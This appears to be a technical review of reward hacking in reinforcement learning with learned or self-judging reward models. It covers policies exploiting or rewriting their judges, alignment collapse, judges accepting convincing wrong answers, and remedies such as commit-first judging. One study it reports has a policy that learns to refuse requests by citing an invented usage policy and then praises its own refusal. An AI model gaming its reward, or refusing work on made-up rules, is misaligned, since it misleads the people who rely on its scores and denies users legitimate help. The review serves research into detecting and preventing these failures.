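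4. The judge trains on the pair with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The answers Math-Verify accepts are usually correct, but it misses many other correct ones. On a labelled test set, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, but it missed another 204 correct answers, often because of their format. Its precision makes it useful for choosing positive examples, and the learned judge can still accept correct answers in unusual formats when it scores the policy.

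The researchers trained two small models on 10,000 problems. The table shows their final accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Fixed judge | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Judge updated with the policy | 58.05% | 34.88% |

With the fixed judge, the Qwen model's accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% near step 120, while its training reward jumped to almost 1. Its final accuracy was much lower, which suggests that the decline continued. With joint updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy had no such drop.

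The jointly updated judge's accuracy on a separate benchmark of labelled answers stayed close to 89.7% throughout training. The judge that the policy learned to exploit had started from the same weights, with nearly the same benchmark accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore did not reveal the exploit in advance or show that the updates had prevented it.

It is less clear how the updates prevent exploitation. The wrong answers in the judge's training pairs are rewrites by the assistant, so they may not resemble the answers the policy had used to fool the fixed judge. The experiment also changes two things at once, because the updated judge receives both new weights and a steady supply of outside evidence. Hong and colleagues did not test updates without the answer key. Math-Verify, which provides that evidence, came within half a point of the full method on Qwen when used alone, and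 when the researchers rounded the judge's scores to 0 or 1, the full method scored slightly lower than Math-Verify alone (57.15% against 57.55%).

### The policy as leader, the judge as follower

Both experiments treat the policy's answers as useful new data for the judge, but by producing those answers the policy also influences the judge that will score it next. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this influence as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the policy leads by producing answers, and the reward model responds by fitting to labels on them.

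Write θ for the policy's weights, φ for the judge's, and V(θ, φ) for the policy's usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. The judge minimises a loss L(θ, φ), its average error on the policy's answers. L depends on θ because the policy supplies those answers. If φ\*(θ) is the judge that results from complete retraining on them, what the policy eventually obtains is

F(θ) = V(θ, φ\*(θ)).

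Here θ appears twice, so the chain rule gives two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂V/∂θ + (∂V/∂φ) × (dφ\*/dθ).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which GRPO and PPO estimate while treating the judge as fixed. The second, the steering term, measures how a change in the policy changes the retrained judge, and how that in turn changes the policy's score.

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, make the steering term easier to read. The influence of a training example is the direction and amount by which a fitted model would shift if that example counted slightly more. An example that the model already fits perfectly has no influence, while one with a large error can have a lot. In symbols, the influence of an answer y is

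I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y),

where ∇ℓ(y) is the gradient of the judge's error on y with respect to φ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves. When the policy makes an answer more probable, that answer counts for more in the judge's training data. The total shift in the judge is therefore the sum of these influences, each weighted by how much the answer's probability changes:

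dφ\*/dθ = average of I(y) × ∇log π(y).

The ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with the score r(y) where I(y) stands here. Adding the two terms shows that the full gradient is an ordinary policy gradient for a different reward,

r(y) + g · I(y),

where g is the average gradient of the judge's score with respect to φ over the policy's answers. If the judge learns by minimising the squared difference between its score and the true value u(y), the added part becomes

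g · I(y) = −(r(y) − u(y)) × g · H⁻¹∇r(y).

When the last factor is positive, an overrated answer receives a penalty and an underrated one a bonus.

### A small example

Suppose the policy writes short answers of 100 words and long answers of 300. The judge has a single weight φ, and its score is φ times the length in hundreds of words. The short answers are truly worth 4 and the long ones 2. If the policy writes both equally often, the best fit is φ = 1. In the same units, the average length is 2 and the average squared length is 5, so g = 2 and H = 5.

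| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 4 | 2 |
| Judge's score | 1 | 3 |
| Steering term | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| Score plus steering term | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The judge's score favours the long answer, but the full gradient favours the short one, which is truly better.

Ordinary training optimises only the score, so the policy moves towards long answers. Once it writes only long answers, retraining the judge gives φ = 2/3. The judge now scores long answers at exactly 2, their true value, so a check on the policy's current answers would find no error. But it scores short answers at 0.67 when their true value is 4, a slightly larger error than before. Average quality has fallen from 3 to 2, and further rounds change nothing, so the policy and judge have reached a poor equilibrium even though the labels are perfect.

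A policy that starts with an equal mix of long and short answers and follows the full gradient ends up writing only short answers, with a true value of 4. But if the policy already writes long answers more than about 71% of the time, the full gradient also favours long answers.

The full gradient also raises the score after retraining, which may differ from the true value. The two agree on average when the judge minimises squared error and can freely adjust a constant in its score, because the best fit then has an average error of zero on the policy's answers. F(θ) is then the average true value minus the KL penalty. If the labels are biased, F(θ) is instead the average biased label minus that penalty, and the policy gains by steering the judge towards the bias.

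### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" to describe ordinary training failing to reach the leader–follower optimum because it omits the steering term. The policy exploits errors in the judge, its answers become the judge's next training data, and retraining on them preserves or strengthens those errors. A correction may also come too late, because the policy may have shifted to another kind of overrated answer by the time the judge lowers its score for the first. In either case, true quality collapses, and this can happen without diversity falling first.

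They prove a version of this for an idealised model in which answers are points in space and the judge's score is linear in the answer. Each round, the policy produces one answer, the best response to the current judge. That answer always points in the same direction as the judge's weights, so fitting the judge to it can lengthen or shorten the weights but never turn them towards the true optimum. The answers therefore all lie on one line, which usually misses the true optimum, and the process settles beyond the best point on that line.

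Two simulations in which the true value is known support the argument. In the first, only three of the answer's 50 coordinates affect the true value. Against a linear judge, the ordinary policy made increasing use of the other 47, and true value fell. In the second, the answer has 10 coordinates and the judge is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy approached the optimum and then drifted away from it.

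A larger network, with two layers of 256 units, largely eliminated the failure. Keeping the full history of answers did too, bringing the policy close to the optimum. The original store held 50 answers, which covered the last ten rounds at five new answers per round, and enlarging it to 500 did not reliably help. Both remedies worked without changing the ordinary policy gradient, so omitting the steering term is not enough on its own to cause collapse.

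### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that the judge's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Without strong convexity, there may be several best-fitting judges, and φ\*(θ) may not change smoothly as the policy changes. Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption at 81 points during the neural-network simulation, and it failed at all of them.

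The derivation also assumes that the judge is fully retrained between policy updates. In the neural-network simulation, the policy took 15 steps before each update of the judge, which learned from a small store of recent answers. In the language-model experiment, the policy and judge each took one optimiser step every four prompts. A judge that only partly adapts will shift by a different amount than the formula predicts, and perhaps in a different direction.

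Access to the true value is an even stronger requirement. The simulations have it built in, but a training run for open-ended answers has only labels from people or models. The theory therefore shows a real incentive in the coupled system, but its exact size in a large reward model is unknown.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), puts the steering term back into the policy's reward with an adjustable weight γ. Computing H⁻¹ for a large network is impractical, so the method makes three approximations. It replaces H with the identity matrix, uses the gradient of the answer's own score instead of the average gradient g, and works with the current judge instead of a fully retrained one. For squared error, the correction becomes

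−(r(y) − u(y)) × |∇r(y)|².

In the neural-network simulation, leaving out H⁻¹ changed the direction of the correction very little. The two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. This supports using the version without H⁻¹, which takes less compute. But because the loss was not convex, both versions may differ from the true effect of retraining.

With this correction, the policy reached or came close to the optimum in both simulations. But the correction contains the true value u(y), which ordinary training never receives. If k stands for |∇r(y)|², the reward under FPO is

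r − γk(r − u) = (1 − γk)r + γku,

a mixture of the judge's score and the truth. In the 50-coordinate simulation, γ is 0.1 and k is 12 at the optimum, so the reward there is 1.2 times the true value minus 0.2 times the judge's score. The success of FPO may thus come largely from direct access to the truth.

A second version, called lookahead, avoids this. One gradient step on an answer changes the judge's score for it by approximately the correction above multiplied by the learning rate, so the change in score between two successive versions of the judge can serve as an estimate of that correction. In effect, the method extends the judge's latest change in the same direction. If an update has just lowered an answer's score, the policy is trained as if the score were still too high. For judges that learn from pairs, the method uses the change in the score difference between the two answers.

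Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers, and the method selected one by score and trained the policy on it. The judge was a smaller language model in which only the final scoring layer could change. A frozen copy of the original Llama model supplied the "true" preferences, based on how predictable each answer was under that model.

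After training, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
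| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Lookahead is the fairer test of steering because it queries the frozen model no more often than ordinary training does. It correctly identified whether the judge was overrating an answer 92.7% of the time. Its advantage in the final comparison was small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 from a single training run.

The other version's larger advantage is difficult to interpret. Its "true" preferences reward text that the original model finds predictable, which is not necessarily truthful. The grading instructions also penalise confident falsehoods, which a model can avoid by declining to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, this version said that it could not provide information, while the other two correctly answered that none do. The comparison also leaves out the original Llama model,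 so it does not show that ordinary training had made the policy worse.

### Why retraining helped in some experiments and failed in others

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers used different baselines. Wolf et al. and Hong et al. found that retraining the judge worked better than keeping it fixed. Gauthier et al. compared ordinary retraining with FPO and with a known optimum, and found that it fell short. They did not test a fixed judge, so their results don't show that retraining is worse than leaving the judge alone. In the example of short and long answers, a judge fixed at φ = 1 would also have led the policy to write only long ones.

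| Experiment | Source of new labels | Data for retraining | Result of ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, policy restarted | Gold reward model | All rounds | Less overoptimisation each round |
| Hong and colleagues | Answer key and rule-based checker | Current correct answers and altered copies | No collapse in accuracy |
| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Known true value | Last 50 answers | Policy drifts from the optimum |
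| Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Known true value | Full history | Policy approaches the optimum |

Every experiment in the table used labels from outside the loop, and the simulation that failed had perfect labels, so the source of the labels can't explain the difference. But none of the experiments retrained the judge on labels from a model that shares the judge's blind spots, which could well happen when developers use one language model to label training data for another. The favourable results may not hold in that case.

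The judge's capacity explains part of this. A judge that cannot represent the true ranking will misrank some answers however good its labels are, as the one-weight judge did. The larger network in the simulation and the larger reward models in Wolf and colleagues' experiments did better. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, only the judge's last layer could learn.

The coverage of the data also matters. Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they kept every round's preferences, and keeping the full history also prevented most of the damage in the neural-network simulation. That simulation was an especially hard case because the policy's answers in each round were almost identical. The random variation between them started at 0.1 and shrank to 0.001, while the region of high true value was more than ten times as wide as the initial variation. Fifty recent answers this similar contain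 very little information about answers outside their narrow range.

The example of short and long answers shows how capacity and coverage depend on each other. If the judge could also adjust a constant, it would fit both kinds of answer exactly, and even a few labelled short answers in its training data would be enough for it to rank the two kinds correctly. But once the policy has stopped writing short answers, they have to come from stored data, a restarted policy or another source.

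## How self-judged training rewards convincing errors

Unlike the retrained judges above, a model that grades its own answers often has neither outside labels nor an answer key. C. Zhou ran an experiment that trained a policy on verdicts of this kind. The judge accepted more and more answers, but no more of them were correct. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) takes this experiment as its starting point.

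The explanation rests on three premises:

1. A judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer looks.
2. Some wrong answers look plausible.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and it finds the plausible wrong ones.

Premise 1 can hold even when the judge is able to solve the problem, because it often doesn't work out its own answer to compare. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem when asked separately, but misjudged the same problem after seeing other models' answers. On ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases.

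Premise 2 is hardly controversial. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted about 65% of wrong answers before any training.

Premise 3 is the most open to doubt, because correct answers look plausible too, so a policy could raise its score by getting more questions right. Whether it does that or makes wrong answers more convincing depends on which is easier to learn. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Google DeepMind's alignment team says that convincing a language-model judge is often easier than solving the task.

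### The judge–truth gap and its bound

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Out of all answers, the judge rightly accepts a(1 − n) and wrongly accepts (1 − a)f. Subtracting a from the total gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − an.

Since f can't exceed 1 and n can't fall below 0,

gap ≤ 1 − a.

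The gap reaches this limit only if the judge accepts everything. A judge can overrate a policy that is right 95% of the time by at most 5 percentage points, but it can overrate one that is right 20% of the time by up to 80. The bound follows from the definitions alone, so it holds whether or not the plausibility explanation is correct, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will actually be.

### The self-play experiment

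Zhou's main runs used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as both policy and judge on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To keep accuracy low, Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and required answers in a fixed format. The policy got about 21% of the problems right.

Each run had two iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and the judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the answer key. Answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as accepted. DPO then trained the policy on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question.

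Meanwhile, a program checked the policy's final answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key. Neither the policy nor the judge saw the key, and the results were not used in training.

Averaged over three random seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, leaving a gap of 0.735 between them. The error rates from the seed 0 run show where the increase came from. The last two rows of the table follow from the formulas above if accuracy stays at 0.209.

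| Seed 0 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Discrimination (J) | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| True-positive rate (the sum of the two) | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.507 | 0.709 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 28% | 22% |

The judge already accepted nearly all correct answers at the start, so almost all of the increase in acceptances came from wrong answers. By the end, its approval carried very little information, since 22% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 21% of all answers.

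Zhou also ran the loop with the answer key as the reward. The judge's pass rate did not inflate in this control, so DPO alone did not cause the inflation in the self-judged run. Accuracy stayed flat in both runs. Because the policy learned little mathematics in such a short run even with perfect rewards, the flat accuracy is weak evidence against the judge. The stronger evidence is that the judge passed a larger share of wrong answers as self-judged training went on.

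Larger models also developed a gap. On a subset of 128 test questions, models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ended with gaps between 0.53 and 0.64. The 8-billion-parameter model came closest to its limit, with a gap of 0.620 out of a possible 0.669.

### Why other judges accept the same errors

When policy and judge are the same model, training might also make the judge more lenient. But that can't explain why separate judges with fixed weights accepted the new answers too. Zhou had a Llama and a Gemma model grade the Qwen policy's answers. After training, all three judges accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of these, none had accepted the earlier version. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 77% of the wrong answers that the smaller one had accepted.

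A panel that requires unanimity should be much harder to fool than a single judge, but only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. They actually all accept 36.5%, because the convincing answers tend to fool all of them. Once the policy has learned to write only convincing wrong answers, all three accept 73% of them.

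If every judge's probability of accepting an answer approaches 1 as the answer becomes more plausible, so does the probability that they all accept it. Averaging the judges' scores or taking a majority vote has the same weakness, since an answer that every judge accepts will also pass.

In the experiment, the panel accepted an answer only when every judge did, yet it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than the 57% that its strictest judge accepted alone. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the panel would have accepted 47%. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from how many wrong answers each judge accepted individually, and a smaller part came from the judges' tendency to accept the same ones.

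Using the panel as the training reward made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the panel's discrimination fell from 0.357 to 0.061. A fourth judge that played no part in training accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Coste and colleagues had more success with ensembles, but they had added random errors to their judges' training labels. Taking the lowest of several scores removes a mistake only if at least one judge doesn't make it.

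Other evidence suggests that judges often make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a specialised grading model with three language models. The specialised model made 84 errors with high confidence, and on 73 of them the median verdict of the three language models was the same wrong answer.

Judges may also fail together because they all lack the same information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three judges to find unsupported claims in text. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The three judges' discrimination (converted from balanced accuracy) was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the source document and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it.

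The problem also affects tasks without a single correct answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a small judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to refuse requests, claim that they broke a usage policy it had invented, and then praise its own refusal. These answers also misled GPT-4.1, a stronger judge not used in training, which preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

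### What carries over to new questions

A policy that only memorised the wrong answers its judge rewarded would do limited harm. Yue and Vance (2026) examined this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 reinforcement-learning runs that trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

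Zhou's policy, by contrast, fooled its judge on questions it had never trained on. The form of the answers may explain the difference. Zhou's policy wrote a short derivation with each result, and a convincing style of derivation can be reused with any wrong number, whereas a wrong date for one battle doesn't help with questions about another. Yue and Vance likewise found that a preference for long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it.

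Models also learned a judge's doubts about a whole category of questions. One training set included twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A strict judge rejected eleven of them, and the trained Llama model then said "I don't know" for 98% of the former states whose capitals it had previously known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it still knew most of them. In another test, changing only the verdicts on these twelve answers from acceptance to rejection raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

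A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this loss, because the judges wrongly rejected the same kind of answer. The vote removed 85% of the category in one model and 95% in the other. The judge–truth gap would not reveal such a loss, since wrongly rejecting correct answers makes the gap smaller.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's most successful remedy makes the judge write down its own final answer first, then accept the policy's answer only if the two match. This commit-first rule lowered the false-positive rate to 0.012, although the judge could still see the policy's answer from the start. Telling the judge to work the problem out for itself, also with the policy's answer in view, left the rate at 0.719.

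That figure comes from 128 questions, so it amounts to about one wrong acceptance, but a larger test supports it. When the judge answered all 1,319 test questions without seeing the policy's answers, its false-positive rate was again about 0.01, and it accepted 97% of correct answers. Having a Llama judge commit to its own answer first raised discrimination from 0.08 to 0.91.

In earlier work on a similar idea, Zheng and colleagues reduced GPT-4's grading failures from 14 in 20 to 6 by asking it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 by giving it a reference answer it had written separately.

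The rule works because it limits how a wrong answer can pass. To match one, the judge's own answer must also be wrong. If the judge reaches its answer independently of the policy's, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − c,

where c is the judge's accuracy when it solves the questions alone, measured on the questions that the policy gets wrong. Independence matters because a shown answer could otherwise persuade the judge to make the same mistake. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling at about 0.07. The 0.719 under the first instruction is ten times as high, so that judge cannot have been working independently.

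Combining the two bounds gives a much smaller limit on the gap:

gap ≤ (1 − a)(1 − c).

The observed false-positive rate can be lower than 1 − c, where c is the accuracy, because two wrong answers often differ. At an accuracy of 0.209, the observed rate is about 0.055 instead of 0.791.

Zhou then had the judge answer the questions without seeing the policy's answers, and rewarded the policy when its answer matched the judge's. Over three seeds, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Neither reward improved accuracy.

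Some of the advantage of having the judge solve the problems itself may come from extra computation. In a repetition with a Gemma policy, that judge could write 2,048 tokens with its reasoning mode on, while the judge that scored shown answers could write only 256.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Committing first helps only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou tested this on 120 programming problems, where the judge picked its favourite from 16 candidate programs and hidden tests checked whether the programs worked. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

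Gozel found the same pattern in a small study of code search. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for twelve rounds, and each new batch built on the two best-scoring programs. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The table counts the programs in each of two 96-program runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests.

| Task | Judge's own success rate | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
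|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 1 of 3 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 0 of 3 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks. On the duration task, the judge's own solution passed two thirds of the hidden checks. In one run, optimisation led the programs to reproduce the judge's mistake, and they settled at exactly the same pass rate while their score was 0.99.

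Gozel proposes asking the judge to solve each task a few times beforehand, which costs pennies, and using commit-first judging only on tasks the judge can solve. The interval task casts some doubt on the reliability of this test. Commit-first judging succeeded completely there, but the judge solved the task in only one of three separate attempts, so the result may have involved some luck. A smaller model can also be the safer choice. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 faulty programs in 96.

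The study covers four tasks, but the generator solved two of them too easily for them to test anything. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated judges. The study's survey of standard evaluation software is easier to check. None of the 24 default judge configurations to which the rule could apply used it, and nine included the weaker instruction to reason step by step with the answer in view.

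### Answers that cannot be matched

The rule also requires answers that a judge can match to a reference. Two correct solutions to a school maths problem end in the same number, but two good summaries may have few sentences in common. Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference helped judges on single-answer questions but harmed them on news summaries. Adding a reference summary to the original article erased 82% of the precision the judge had gained from seeing the article. The judge presumably treated acceptable differences from the reference as faults.

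References can still guide a judge without serving as a strict standard. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that models improved more on open-ended tasks when they judged their own answers with a good reference than without one. But those references came from people or stronger models, so this kind of self-improvement depends on outside evidence.

### Where self-reward works

The bound suggests that the gap should be small when a policy solves nearly all of its problems, because there are few wrong answers to overrate. High-accuracy settings do show little gap. Zhou's main experiment found a large gap, but it suppressed reasoning on problems that the same model could otherwise mostly solve. The result therefore describes a policy working near the limit of its ability, not ordinary performance on GSM8K.

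Even in the risky range, inflation does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds and fell slightly in the other two. Accuracy stayed at about 24% in all five. The inflated runs produced longer answers, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. A sudden increase in answer length may therefore be a useful warning, though an exploit need not make answers longer.

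Self-reward has also produced real gains. In *RLSR*, Simonds and colleagues (2025) trained models on their own verdicts in symbolic integration and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They report that accuracy on integration reached 43%, an 8% improvement over the base model. These tasks suit a self-judge because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The judge can calculate whether an expression equals the target, or differentiate a proposed integral. Premise 1 fails here because the judge has a practical way to test correctness.

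Even so, policies learned to exploit the judge under three of the four judging prompts the researchers tried. Small judges were especially vulnerable to misleading formatting and calculations, while GPT-4o resisted them much better. The judge also stayed fixed throughout, so the gains don't show what would happen if it changed with the policy.

Telling a successful run from one with inflated scores requires a hidden check, and judges can replace only some of the true labels this check needs. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's biases can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Measuring an accuracy near 20% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 checked answers, so even the best use of such a judge would leave about 125 to check.

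## How updating the policy can change its own judge

When one model both writes and grades answers, there are two ways it can come to accept more of them without writing better ones. In exploitation, the policy finds answers that an unchanged judge wrongly rewards. In rewriting, updating the policy changes the judge's scoring because the two share weights. Zhou's self-play experiment involved exploitation, since separate judges with fixed weights also accepted the new wrong answers. But a rising false-positive rate doesn't by itself show which is happening. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in the three Gemma runs with inflated scores, and either process could have caused that rise.

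A saved copy of the original judge can separate exploitation from rewriting. Suppose the original judge accepted 66 of 100 answers before training and accepts 80 of the new ones, while the current judge accepts 90 of the same new answers. If the number of correct answers hasn't changed, exploitation accounts for 14 of the extra acceptances and rewriting for 10. This doesn't show how much damage each caused, because a policy trained against a fixed judge would have learned to write different answers. Measuring the damage takes two training runs that differ only in whether the judge can change. Chen and Pan (2026) did this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* with models that generate images and score them.

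### Why stopping the reward gradient is not enough

A unified image generator can both produce images and answer questions about them. Scale-RAE, the main model in the experiment, uses a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to read the prompt and a second network with 2.4 billion to produce a latent, an array of numbers that a decoder can turn into an image. The language model can also read the latent and judge whether it matches the prompt, which saves the compute needed to render the image. Its score is the logit (the raw output before conversion to a probability) for the answer "Yes".

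Chen and Pan trained the generator with a form of GRPO, using 12 images per prompt. Their method applies a stop-gradient, treating each image's advantage as a constant when computing the update. *REAL* (2026) points out that the usual policy gradient assumes the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters. When the generator and judge share weights, the reward does depend on them, so without a stop-gradient the update could raise the score by adjusting the judge directly.

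An invented model with a single shared weight w shows what the stop-gradient leaves in place. The policy writes a long answer with probability s(w), where s is the logistic function, and a short one otherwise. The judge gives long answers a score of w and short ones zero. The average score is w × s(w), and its slope is

w × s(w)(1 − s(w)) + s(w).

The first term comes from changing how often the policy writes long answers, and the second from changing the judge. At w = 1 they are about 0.20 and 0.73. The stop-gradient removes the second term, but with a learning rate of 1 the first still moves w from 1 to about 1.2. This raises the judge's score for long answers to about 1.2, even though no gradient passed through that score. In a real network, this side effect could raise or lower any particular score, and it may be harmless.

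In Scale-RAE, the shared part is an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen base model. A shared judge uses the base model plus the current adapter, so every policy update changes the judge. A fixed judge uses only the base model.

### The two-by-two experiment

The experiment tested two kinds of judge, each with either fixed or shared weights. The semantic judge is the "Yes" score described above. The denoising judge adds noise to a finished latent and measures how well the model predicts the path back, a measure that has little to do with whether the image fits the prompt. All four combinations trained the same adapters at the same size, so the fixed and shared versions of each judge differed only in the weights used to compute the score. Each combination ran with five random seeds for 2,000 training steps.

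For outside evidence, Chen and Pan averaged the scores of three models that predict human preferences between images (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward). They also measured how well images matched their prompts using two benchmarks, GenEval (which focuses on objects) and DPG-Bench. None of these scores affected training in this part of the study.

| Judge | Weights | GenEval change (points) | DPG-Bench change (points) | Diversity (start = 1) |
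|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Fixed | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Fixed | −0.3 | not reported | 0.61 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | not reported | 0.56 |

The GenEval score started at 49.5 out of 100 and fell by 7.6 points with a judge that never changed, a substantial loss due entirely to the policy exploiting the judge. The further 1.8 points lost under weight sharing would, on their own, be weak evidence that updating the policy changed the judge, because the standard error across seeds in the study's other runs is often about one point.

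The difference is clearer in the outside panel's scores. In a separate set of runs, they fell by 0.58 standardised units with a fixed judge and 1.19 with a shared one, and the ranges across seeds did not overlap. Exploitation alone therefore produced about half of the loss seen with a shared judge when measured by the panel, compared with about four fifths when measured by GenEval.

In the semantic runs, the trained policies' images matched their prompts less well. For example, a cat that should have looked out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Diversity stayed high, so the policy had not collapsed onto a few images. The images also remained typical of the original model, staying within the 95th percentile of a likelihood-based distance computed on that model's own samples.

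Three human raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had produced them, and their judgments showed the same pattern. They judged the original model's image more faithful to the prompt than the fixed-judge policy's in 68% of decided votes, and more faithful than the shared-judge policy's in 74%. They had no clear preference on visual quality. When they found a trained policy's image less faithful, they most often cited the action or pose, and seldom the kind of object.

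The denoising runs had the opposite pattern, with much lower diversity and almost no change in GenEval, so loss of diversity is an unlikely explanation for the semantic failure. Sharing weights made no clear difference in these runs either, but they are a limited test of whether sharing is harmless with other judges, because training barely raised the denoising score.

### Testing the judge on a fixed probe

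A shared judge that added two points to every score would inflate the scores but rank images as well as before. To test whether the judge had become worse at ranking, Chen and Pan built a fixed probe of 300 prompts before training, each with one latent that satisfies the prompt and one that doesn't, and had the judge score the same set at every checkpoint. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the judge ranks the good latent above the bad one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

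The fixed judge scored 0.812 throughout. The shared judge fell to a median of 0.630, with the five seeds between 0.610 and 0.669, so it lost more than half of its advantage over chance. It did worst on near-misses (0.585), where the bad latent partly fits the prompt, but it also got worse at rejecting noise (0.662).

The probe doesn't show whether the policy is exploiting the judge. A fixed judge always gets the same result, because neither it nor the test changes, so its AUC was still 0.812 when the policy had lost 7.6 points on GenEval. The judge in *Cooper* also kept its accuracy on a fixed benchmark whether or not the policy could exploit it. Detecting exploitation requires scoring the policy's current answers with something other than the judge.

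### Why refreshing on the judge's own labels fails

The fixed semantic judge's rank correlation with the outside panel on current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Part of this drop may be statistical, since training removes low-scoring images and correlations tend to shrink when scores cover a narrower range. But the drop is also consistent with the judge becoming stale, which retraining is meant to fix.

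A judge does not always become stale as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a judge calibrated beforehand so that its stated probabilities matched its actual success rate. Over 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the judge's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average. The average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat.

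Chen and Pan tested refreshing the judge without outside evidence. They trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, the judge labelled the policy's current images, trained on its own labels and was then held fixed for the next round. After each refresh, its agreement with the panel recovered briefly, then fell again within the round. Across three seeds, the median peak agreement fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth.

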